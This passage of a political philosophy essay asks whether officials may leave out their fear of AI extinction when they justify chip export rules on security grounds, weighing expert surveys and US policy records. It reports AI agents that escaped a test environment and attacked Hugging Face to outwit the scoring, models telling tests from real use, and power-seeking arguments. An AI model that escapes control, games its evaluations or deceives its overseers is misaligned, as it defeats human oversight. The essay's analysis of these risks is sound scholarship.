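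The argument therefore has to govern how a trustee decides, but not everything that motivates her. If ice cream is the best purchase, and Ada would have bought it even if she hated it, Ben is no worse off for her also looking forward to eating it. This standard is much closer to Neblo's counterfactual test than to a rule that public reasons must be what motivates her.

Unlike Ada, who serves her own tastes, an official who fears human extinction wants the wide licensing rule because she thinks it will protect all the owners. If the owners can assess existential concern by common standards, she has a good claim to be acting in their common interest, though she may still fail to answer to them.

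Wong compares officials to a fund manager, who may buy shares his client doubts will rise if he can defend the choice by standards they both accept. Suppose the manager buys shares in a mining company because he expects the currency to collapse, but tells his client only that the company pays good dividends. He believes this and is trying to make the client money, but the client cannot question the forecast behind the investment. An official who chooses the wide rule because of extinction risk, but defends it only on security grounds, leaves citizens in much the same position if security concerns alone would have led her to choose the narrow rule.

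### Believing that others have reasons

Vallier's convergence view requires officials to hold a different belief. Vallier separates justification from deliberation, the process in which people argue about a law. A citizen can have sufficient reason to accept a law even if nobody ever states that reason, so the need for laws to be justified does not by itself settle what anyone must say in a debate.

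Under his Principle of Convergent Restraint, a legislator must therefore believe that each person a proposed law will bind has sufficient reason of their own to accept it. Those people need not share a reason with one another or with the legislator.

This condition can be hard to meet. A legislator who supports the wide chip rule must believe it is justified both to hawks who worry about foreign armies and to an exporter who would lose half his customers. If she thinks the exporter would still prefer no rule after correcting his mistakes, then under the principle she should not support the rule, however strong the security case seems to her.

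But the principle does not restrict her motives. She could support the rule because she fears extinction, because her party told her to, or because she owns shares in a company that would benefit. She complies as long as she sincerely believes that everyone has sufficient reason to accept the rule. Her fear may also contribute to the rule's justification, since she is a citizen too and it may be her reason for accepting the rule. The trustee argument gives us a way to object to a legislator who supports the rule because she owns shares, which Vallier's principle alone does not.

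The Principle of Convergent Restraint also does not tell a legislator how much to disclose. According to Wong, Vallier accepts that dishonesty is disrespectful but denies that this supports an accessibility requirement. Vallier thinks other moral rules can deal with dishonesty, but Wong complains that he does not say clearly which rules. A legislator who wants to know whether she may keep quiet about extinction therefore has to look outside the principle.

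### Judges

Judges have the most fully worked-out duty of sincerity. Schwartzman bases it on a principle of legal justification, which holds that a court's decision is legitimate only if the judge has sufficient reasons for it. Under this principle, a trial judge who sustains an objection may not have to explain why, but he must still have a reason.

People who go to court voluntarily are asking a judge to assess their arguments, since they could get an arbitrary answer by tossing a coin. Ruth Bader Ginsburg reported that her appeals court offered prompt decisions to parties who would give up a written opinion, and that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there. Schwartzman thinks people forced into court by law have an even stronger claim to reasons, because they did not choose the process and the state will enforce its result. Later litigants also have a claim, since the decision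 may bind them as precedent.

Schwartzman then argues that judges must normally publish their reasons, so that others can find mistakes in them. Publication also encourages a judge to take more care, because she knows critics will read what she writes.

The legal philosopher Martin Golding objects that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how well the judge reasons in the opinion, not on whether she believes that reasoning. Schwartzman replies that judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons if they give the ones they believe are sufficient. This is plausible as a general rule, but it would not cover a poor judge who copied a better colleague's argument without believing it.

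These arguments do not require full candour, because a judge who sincerely states one sufficient reason has given the justification she owes to the people her decision governs. She may publish further reasons in a separate concurring opinion, but Schwartzman thinks nobody has grounds to complain if she doesn't.

A single sufficient reason explains less about a minister's decision than about a judge's. A judge often has to choose between only two outcomes, but a minister usually has many possible rules to choose from, and the same danger might justify several of them.

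Schwartzman allows that a judge may face laws so unjust that she has to consider resigning, openly refusing to apply them, or misstating what they require, though he expects this to be rare in constitutional democracies. The judge he has in mind cannot justify an immoral law to the people subject to it. An official who fears extinction might think her own situation is just as extreme, but she thinks she has an excellent justification and prefers not to give it.

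### Justice Powell's signature

In his talk at the University of Virginia, Schwartzman takes the story of Justice Powell and *Frank Lyon Company* from John Jeffries's biography of Powell. Justice Blackmun wrote the opinion in *Frank Lyon* during the months he spent deciding whether to join Powell's opinion in *Bakke*, the affirmative action case. Powell reportedly said in private that he would have fired an associate at his old law firm for work like that. He joined Blackmun's opinion anyway, telling a clerk, "we don't want to upset Harry in Bakke".

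Powell violated the principle of judicial sincerity only if he rejected Blackmun's reasoning. Schwartzman says that if Powell thought that reasoning sufficient but would have preferred another ground, he was not fully candid, though the litigants had no reason to complain.

Powell's remarks do not show whether he rejected the reasoning, since a lawyer can despise a draft for its logic or for its prose. His comment about *Bakke* shows why he signed, but he could have wanted to please Blackmun whatever he thought of the reasoning. Even if he accepted it, his motive for signing apparently had little to do with tax law. Schwartzman's principle permits a judge to sign an opinion he accepts for an unrelated motive, because the principle does not apply to motives.

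Someone who thinks of judges as trustees may be less comfortable, since Powell seems to have used his vote in one case to protect his position in another. But if he believed the outcome was right and the reasoning sufficient, it is hard to see what he took from the losing party in *Frank Lyon*.

### Rules that many people write

Unlike many judicial opinions, a chip rule has no single author. An adviser may write the security case, a minister may sign it, and a commission may vote to adopt it. They can all have different beliefs about it.

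The adviser is supplying an argument for someone else to use. She may draft a case she doesn't find convincing, as a lawyer may for a client, provided she is honest with the minister about its strength. If she knows that the security case supports only a narrow rule, she should say so. If she hides this because she fears extinction and wants the wide rule, the minister may believe her and sincerely repeat the case to the public. If only the minister's sincerity counted, a department could mislead the public without anyone who spoke publicly being insincere. Civil servants are among the officials on Wong's list, so the trustee argument applies to the adviser even though nothing is published under her name.

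The minister asserts the argument herself when she signs it, even if she wrote none of it. The legal scholar David Shapiro, whom Schwartzman quotes, says that a problem of candour arises when a judge "writes or supports a statement he does not believe to be so", and the same applies to a minister. She will often have to trust her staff about missiles or computer chips, and she can sincerely assert what they tell her. But if Quong is right that her belief must be reasonable, she can't avoid responsibility by refusing to ask questions. If she suspects that her adviser wanted the rule for another reason, she should ask whether the security case would have led to the same rule.

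A body that adopts a statement for mixed reasons is harder to assess. Schwartzman considers a judge whose two colleagues have written an opinion that gives two reasons for an outcome he supports. He thinks one reason is sufficient and the other is wrong. He cannot sincerely sign the opinion as it stands, so he must either persuade them to remove the bad reason or write his own opinion. But if his colleagues think both reasons are necessary and drop one to win his vote, they are being insincere, because they have signed an opinion they believe is inadequate.

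Critics say that such a strict rule would divide courts and weaken their authority. Schwartzman replies that they have little evidence. The Supreme Court's unanimity in *Brown v. Board of Education* didn't prevent massive resistance to desegregation in Southern states, and the Court kept broad public support after its bitterly divided decision in *Bush v. Gore*. We can't tell from these cases, though, how much worse the resistance to *Brown* would have been if some justices had dissented.

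Ministers in a cabinet that must present a single position cannot publish separate opinions. They can agree to state only the reasons they all think sufficient, or say openly that different ministers relied on different reasons. The second option would suit a convergence theorist, who does not need them to agree on a reason.

A group's decision can fail a test of sincerity even when most of its supporters are sincere. Suppose a commission of seven adopts the wide chip rule by five votes to two, and all five supporters sign a statement that security justifies it. Three of them believe this. The other two think security is not enough and support the rule because they fear extinction, so they are insincere by Schwartzman's standard. If everyone had voted on security alone, the rule would have lost by four votes to three. The commission's decision therefore also fails the counterfactual test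 when we apply it to the group, as Neblo mainly does.

Now suppose that four of the five supporters believe the statement. If everyone had voted on security alone, the rule would still have passed by four votes to three, so the hidden fear did not change the result. The fifth supporter is still insincere, because she signed a statement she did not believe. Citizens could complain about her conduct, but not that the commission adopted the rule only because of a reason it kept from them.

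A commission has no beliefs apart from those of its members, and when they leave, their successors will have to apply the rule using the reasons on record. Chrisman's idea of discursive integrity is useful here because citizens can check whether a body keeps to its stated reasons without knowing what anyone privately thought. If the commission said the rule was needed to keep chips away from foreign armies, it should be willing to license a hospital that poses no such risk, and to reconsider the rule if the military danger passes. Members who voted for the rule to reduce the risk of extinction may find this frustrating, but they should still keep to the reasons they signed.

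## Whether fear of extinction from AI can be a public reason

The commissioners who feared extinction but signed a security case may have had no need to hide anything. If existential concern is itself a public reason, they could have put it in their statement and let other citizens judge it. The concern combines three claims, and a citizen can accept one while rejecting another:

- Human survival is worth protecting.
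- Advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of ending it.
- Extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

A mother can fear that AI will kill her children without having any opinion about people who might live in the year 3000.

### The value of survival

Hardly anyone disputes that a government should keep its citizens alive. If it may protect them from a foreign army, it may presumably protect them from AI as well.

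A few philosophers deny that the end of humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions two of their reasons, that our descendants might suffer and that wiser and more numerous posthuman beings might replace us. Both views belong to comprehensive doctrines. They are also mainly about whether humanity should continue, not whether anything may kill the people alive now, and someone who wishes that nobody would have children can still object to being murdered.

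Existential concern also covers losses comparable to extinction, such as humans permanently losing control of their future to AI systems that keep them alive. If political power belongs to all citizens jointly, as Rawls holds, losing it forever is a political harm that citizens can recognise whatever their religion.

### How far researchers disagree

The claim about AI's chance of ending humanity is much more contentious. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about it several times and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the group collected the answers in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the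 group removed people it had invited by mistake.

On the main question, respondents gave a mean chance of 18.3 per cent that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

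The commentator Richard Hanania goes too far when he concludes, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. The lower quartile he cites was 1 per cent, so three quarters of the respondents gave a chance of 1 per cent or more, and few people would board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is now mainly of historical interest, but people still quote it. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 per cent. DailyAI, a news site, reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The figures vary because AI Impacts asked about the subject in four ways and got a different share each time. The lowest came from a question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, with "extremely bad" as one possible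 outcome. The questions that asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment produced shares from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent, according to the passage IFLScience quotes from the study. One of them added a time limit of 100 years.

Critics doubt that such surveys measure expert opinion well. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. In a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposes they were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. A reported share of 40 per cent would then mean a true share of about 20 per cent. The same assumption would reduce the later survey's 51 per cent to about 26 per cent.

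Nobody knows the size of this bias, but a quarter of the field would still be too many people to dismiss as cranks. The survey may also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it sampled from. Some of them are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

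In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts a narrower question about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Extinction would require many more deaths, so the same experts would presumably consider it less likely.

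*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a study that put the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the median in the latest human survey, but it adds little, since the models learned from what people had written.

### Science that is not controversial

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that when citizens need facts as well as values, public reason may draw on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". This guideline protects citizens from laws that rest on premises they have good cause to doubt. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so on a strict reading the guideline excludes them.

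Rawls does not specify whether a conclusion must be uncontroversial among scientists or among citizens. The philosopher Samuel Freeman, whom Tyndal quotes, thinks it must be uncontroversial among scientists. He would admit settled theories that meet standards experts generally accept, such as genetics, relativity and natural selection, even though, he says, most Americans do not accept Darwinism. He also includes neoclassical price theory, which economists argue about a good deal, so he may not mean "settled" very strictly.

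If Freeman is right, public opinion cannot make extinction from AI a public reason. In a September 2026 Politico poll of about 2,100 American adults, 63 per cent saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 per cent thought it almost certain, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A popularity test would admit the belief that the risk is real and exclude evolution. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) likewise warn against confusing public belief that power is legitimate with its actual legitimacy. They add that expertise does not confer legitimacy either. Agreement among scientists could therefore make a premise usable without settling whether the state may act on it.

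A strict reading might also exclude the security reason. To justify a chip rule on security grounds, an official has to predict that a rival's armed forces would use the chips, that the rival could not buy or make substitutes, and that the difference would matter in a war. Informed people dispute all three predictions. Some of the evidence may also be secret, which would make the security reason even harder to reconcile with Rawls's demand for evidence open to public view.

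The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, helps show how much the guideline would rule out. The report finds robust evidence about some risks, including software vulnerabilities. State-associated attackers already use AI, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But the report also says that it remains uncertain whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and that it is difficult to tell how much material obstacles still hinder people who want biological weapons. Under a strict guideline, an official could say that hostile states use AI in cyberattacks, but not that licensing chip exports would make her country safer.

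If the state accepted this result and made fewer laws until experts agreed, it could not prepare for a war or an epidemic until it was too late. The same assessment describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful measures and waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Under a strict guideline, the state must always wait, but waiting also depends on the disputed forecast that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime.

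An official would not avoid the problem by citing only the survey. Few would dispute that about half of the researchers who answered gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, but a listener deciding whether to support her rule has to judge how far to trust their estimates. AI Impacts itself cautions that even experts may be inaccurate about such an unprecedented event.

### Shared standards of evidence

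Tyndal's test is looser because it requires that a reason be supported by shared standards of evidence and inference, but not that people agree on the conclusion.

He imagines a man who opposes a ban on littering because he thinks litter raises property values, helps the environment and never hurts anyone. When asked for evidence, the man says he feels it intuitively. His fellow citizens may reply that he still has sufficient reason to accept the ban, because he would see the weakness of his case if he reasoned a little better. Without shared standards, they would have no basis for this reply, and his intuitions could defeat the law.

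This test distinguishes between two ministers who both fear extinction from AI. One cites a prophecy, and the other cites experiments on AI systems and an argument with stated premises. Critics can check only the second minister's reasons for errors.

Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and there is no obvious reason to doubt that he believes it. But the strength of an expert's belief helps other citizens only if they trust the expert's judgement or can examine the grounds for the belief. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, in a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories.

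Tyndal's word "support" also requires more than that a claim be open to debate. People can use shared standards to debate whether AI will kill everyone by 2035, but the evidence may not support the claim that it will. An official who claims only that the chance is too large to ignore has much less to prove.

The looser test would also admit many security forecasts. Claims about extinction risk are easier to check than these forecasts, because researchers publish most of the evidence about that risk. An exporter who doubts that AI could end humanity can read the arguments himself, but he may have to trust the minister about an intelligence assessment.

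### Whether the evidence supports the forecast

Evidence is suggestive but incomplete on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, concludes that current systems cannot yet pose this risk but are improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It also finds that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than before, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly reports early evidence of particular abilities that could undermine human control, but no evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of it.

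In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could outwit it. The attack is good evidence that AI systems can temporarily escape their developers' control and act together, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power over humanity or could get it.

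*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It suggests that regulators ask whether the uncertainty is large enough to deserve sustained analysis, instead of whether catastrophe is likely. This is a deliberately low bar. Evidence can be strong enough to justify funding research but too weak to justify a chip export rule, because the funding coerces only taxpayers, and only slightly, while the rule stops exporters from selling what they make.

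Thorstad criticises the main theoretical argument for expecting a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of it predicts that the following will hold by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and to afford them.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than systems with bad goals that still look attractive to use.
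4. Some of the badly aimed systems will seek power over humans.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so many different AI systems would pursue it. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires that AI systems would accept the permanent ruin of humanity to gain power, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

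Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goals. Developers rewarded one system for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such cases mostly involve simple systems and are far less severe than the failures the argument depends on. He says language models understand morality and instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told only to cure cancer quickly, it ruled out giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. He also argues that mathematical theorems about power-seeking don't provide the missing support.

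Thorstad's distinction between useful power and power sought by any means is a good one. His conversation with GPT-4o is less convincing, because a model's answer to a question about tumours is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments do not establish their conclusion, which is compatible with a 1 or 10 per cent chance of extinction. His paper is also a fair example of a critic assessing existential concern by shared standards, since he identifies the disputed steps and its defenders can respond to them.

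*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply the death of every human. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill all the survivors. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI disaster of this kind has a 5 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent. The total chance could be higher, because AI could also cause extinction without first causing a collapse.

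An official might therefore do better to speak of a catastrophe that could kill a large part of humanity than of extinction. Such a risk is easier to support with evidence, and people don't need to be told that everyone would die to agree that the state should try to prevent it. On the evidence so far, it seems fair to say that the chance of such a catastrophe is not negligible, but not to present any particular percentage as established.

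### People who have not been born

The claim about future generations greatly changes the arithmetic. The expected number of deaths from extinction is the chance that AI kills everyone multiplied by the number of people alive, roughly 8 billion. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born adds them to the 8 billion before multiplying. The table uses a trillion for their number, purely as an illustration.

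| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, living people only | Expected loss, counting a trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | about 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 1 million |

The official can defend costly measures against a 1 in 100 chance of extinction from AI without mentioning future generations. She will probably need to mention them if the chance is one in a million, because the expected deaths among people alive today would then be about 8,000, and other uses of the same money might save more people than that.

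Reasonable citizens disagree about whether to count the future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. Someone who holds this view can think that 8 billion deaths would be a horror and deny that the absence of a trillion future people makes it worse. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whenever it occurs, will think their absence is most of the loss. No experiment could show which of them is right, so the claim that future generations multiply the stakes looks like part of a comprehensive doctrine, even under Tyndal's looser test for evidence.

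Other appeals to the future are easier to defend as public reasons. The preamble to the United States Constitution, one of Rawls's sources of political values, promises liberty to "ourselves and our Posterity", and Rawls thinks each generation owes the next a fair share of savings. These principles concern how we should treat the people who come after us, not how bad it would be if nobody did. An official can also appeal to what living people want for the future, such as a long life for their children, without assigning value to people who may never exist.

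On the convergence view, a citizen's concern for the trillion people not yet born can help justify a rule to her, but not to an exporter who gives those people no weight. If he has also studied the evidence and reasonably concluded that the danger to the living is tiny, fear of extinction gives him no sufficient reason to accept the rule. A consensus theorist could say that the danger to the living still counts as a reason for him, because he can assess it by standards he shares with the official.

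### When the official may leave it out

If the looser test is right, an official who fears for people now alive has a public reason, and she can't appeal to the idea of public reason to justify leaving it out. She may still worry that colleagues will laugh at her or that the bill will lose votes. Those are tactical considerations, so she cannot present her silence as respect for citizens who see the world differently.

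She can have a public reason for her rule without having a sufficient one. The rule must also reduce the danger enough to justify its burdens, and the surveys cannot show whether it would. In the latest survey, 34 per cent of researchers were most optimistic about faster AI progress over the next five years, 34 per cent about slower progress and 29 per cent about the current pace.

If only part of her concern is public, the size of that part may decide whether she passes Neblo's counterfactual test. In the invented example of the two chip rules, she gave the wide rule 30 points for existential benefit and the narrow one 5. Suppose that 10 of the 30 points and 2 of the 5 come from protecting people now alive, and the rest from protecting future generations. Without the points for future generations, the wide rule scores 12 + 10 − 10 = 12 and the narrow rule scores 10 + 2 − 4 = 8. She would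 still choose the wide rule, so she passes. If only 4 of the 30 points and 1 of the 5 come from protecting people now alive, the wide rule scores 6 and the narrow rule 7. She then prefers the wide rule only because of a moral view that her fellow citizens may reasonably reject.

A strict reading of Rawls's guideline would exclude her fear, but it may also exclude her military forecasts, so it is little help if she wants to offer the forecasts in place of the fear. She needs a reading that admits forecasts about security and excludes forecasts of extinction. The best case for such a reading is that wars and cyberattacks have happened many times, while AI has never ended a civilisation. Precedent is a good reason to trust one forecast more than another, but predictions about what a new kind of chip will do for an army in ten years have little precedent either. People who work on security also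 do not seem to treat the two subjects as separate. In a survey on AI and national security, 61 per cent of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for pushing for action, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

If that reading is nevertheless correct, the fear that decided her vote cannot justify the rule, and the security reason she can offer may support only a narrower rule. She must then either give up the wide rule or defend it with an argument that did not persuade her. She would still be free to mention her fear. A requirement about which reasons can justify a law does not forbid anyone to disclose other reasons, as Rawls's proviso shows in the case of religion.

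## What the record shows about security reasons for AI rules

Critics of American AI policy suspect that real officials, like the hypothetical one who fears extinction but talks only about missiles, acted on motives they did not state. Three cases in which officials gave security reasons help test this suspicion: the chip export controls of October 2022, President Biden's executive order on AI a year later, and the Trump administration's policy in 2026. None of the rules, speeches, interviews, testimony or critical accounts described below shows an official hiding an existential concern behind those reasons, though unpublished drafts or messages might.

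Only evidence of what a person said, wrote or did can establish that she had a hidden motive. Her past employers and their donors may be a reason to look for one, but many people disagree with whoever pays for their research.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted China's access to advanced chips on 7 October 2022. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences to send China certain high-performance chips and computers containing them, and set a presumption against granting most of these licences. It also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Americans needed a licence to help make the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

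The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the 2022 controls were China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its human rights abuses. The Bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous military systems, and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that China was using AI to monitor its citizens. The Bureau wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests, so AI was part of the public case from the start, as something a rival could use. The background section setting out these reasons does not mention AI escaping human control. The Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) again described the purpose of the 2022 controls as restricting China's military modernisation.

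Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser announced a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He cited competition with a rival "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and the military uses of computing. He also pointed to the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced the country to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

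Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead could support a much wider rule than the Bureau's examples could. It might justify denying China the chips altogether, even for hospitals, which would be unnecessary if the only goal were to keep them out of missiles. But both statements were public, so people could compare them and ask which one explained the rule.

Tarun Chhabra has since said more about how officials thought. He was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council when he spoke at the event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022), a week before the rule. By September 2025, when Jordan Schneider interviewed him for ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he was head of national security policy at Anthropic. Chhabra said the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but "the easiest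 thing for people to understand" was that the chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or design weapons. He added that this was true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". Schneider guessed that between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the chips went directly to such work.

Chhabra nearly admits that the easiest reason to explain was not the most important one. If nuclear modelling used so few of the chips, it would not justify controls this broad very well. But he doesn't say that fear of extinction mattered more. He argues throughout that AI will help a country that is "actively planning military operations against the United States", and that the United States should not let the race become close. That is also a security reason, and the Bureau had stated part of it when it wrote about AI and military planning.

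Schneider asked Chhabra how much unlikely, science-fiction futures had influenced policy, and what people should do about them now. Chhabra answered with examples of coding tools and cyberattacks, and did not discuss past influence on policy. This could be evasion, but he could equally have answered only one part of a two-part question, as people often do.

Critics trace the controls to people who worried about advanced AI. The fullest version of this account, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, says the controls grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it needs. The idea first became popular among people working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Former staff of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) then took jobs in the White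 House and the Commerce Department, where, according to the article, they drove the policy and "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking". Open Philanthropy, a major donor to CSET, is a foundation with ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing existential risks.

The author also thinks the official reasons are weak, because the Chinese companies that build the most advanced models are civilian and have little to do with the army. But the author does not accuse officials of hiding a fear of extinction. On the author's account, a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. Officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would gain a decisive advantage. Officials who believed this were worried about a rival, and the author thinks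 they were wrong.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), government records show that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was working in the White House when he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. He used a law that lets the government borrow university staff, so Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan then helped design the chip restrictions. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later lobbied to keep export controls. Some people call this a conflict of interest.

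Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe.

The records show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but not why he supported the controls. The newspaper concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Matheny's part in the final rule is also unclear, because he had become head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, in July 2022 (*Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023). And if someone supported the controls to enrich an investor in Anthropic, he would be hiding greed or loyalty, not a fear that AI will kill everyone.

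### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about certain powerful models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the national defence, which might suggest that he cared only about armies and weapons. But the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gives three examples of how a model might do so:

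- by making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically;
- by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden listed loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks in a public document. Companies also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread.

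Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a copy annotated by the security think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre cites leaked information that GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many. Officials said they wanted the threshold to catch future models, not existing ones. We would expect this from people worried about AI escaping control, but also from people worried about future bioweapons.

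Scharre describes all three dangers in the definition as "potential national security risks" and "somewhat speculative". He does not treat loss of control as out of place in a security document.

The definition is strong evidence against the charge that the officials who wrote the order hid a fear of losing control of AI. It is weaker evidence that they did not hide a fear of extinction, because a model could deceive its supervisors without threatening humanity, and the definition does not describe the worst possible outcome. An official who thought extinction was the greatest danger might have written the clause about control without mentioning extinction. Even so, she would have given critics a claim about control that they could question.

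Senators and former officials had also discussed the subject openly six weeks earlier, at a hearing on threats to national security (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked at the National Security Council, warned that AI could speed the spread of bioweapons, cyber weapons, nuclear weapons and "progressively more general intelligence". Senator Mitt Romney saw "enormous risks to humanity at large" and mentioned a proposal to track and restrict powerful chips. Dewey Murdick, then head of CSET, said that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them, but that the government should watch for signs of them. He wanted people worried about present harms and people worried about existential risks to find common ground.

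In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, claimed that the administration saw AI regulation as a chance to restrict speech, and that the order protected established AI companies. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the reporting rules. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million to work on risks from advanced AI, and that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

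According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Fox News reported that RAND also said Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements are compatible with the Politico report, since RAND could have given its recommendations as a written draft, and Matheny's staff could have written that draft without him.

Cruz claimed that the order contained all six policies Alstott had recommended to the Senate. This seems too strong. Alstott suggested that the government could hold back an unsafe model until its developer fixed it, but the order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, as Scharre noted in the CNAS commentary. Even if all six matched, that would show only that officials had taken advice Alstott gave in a public hearing.

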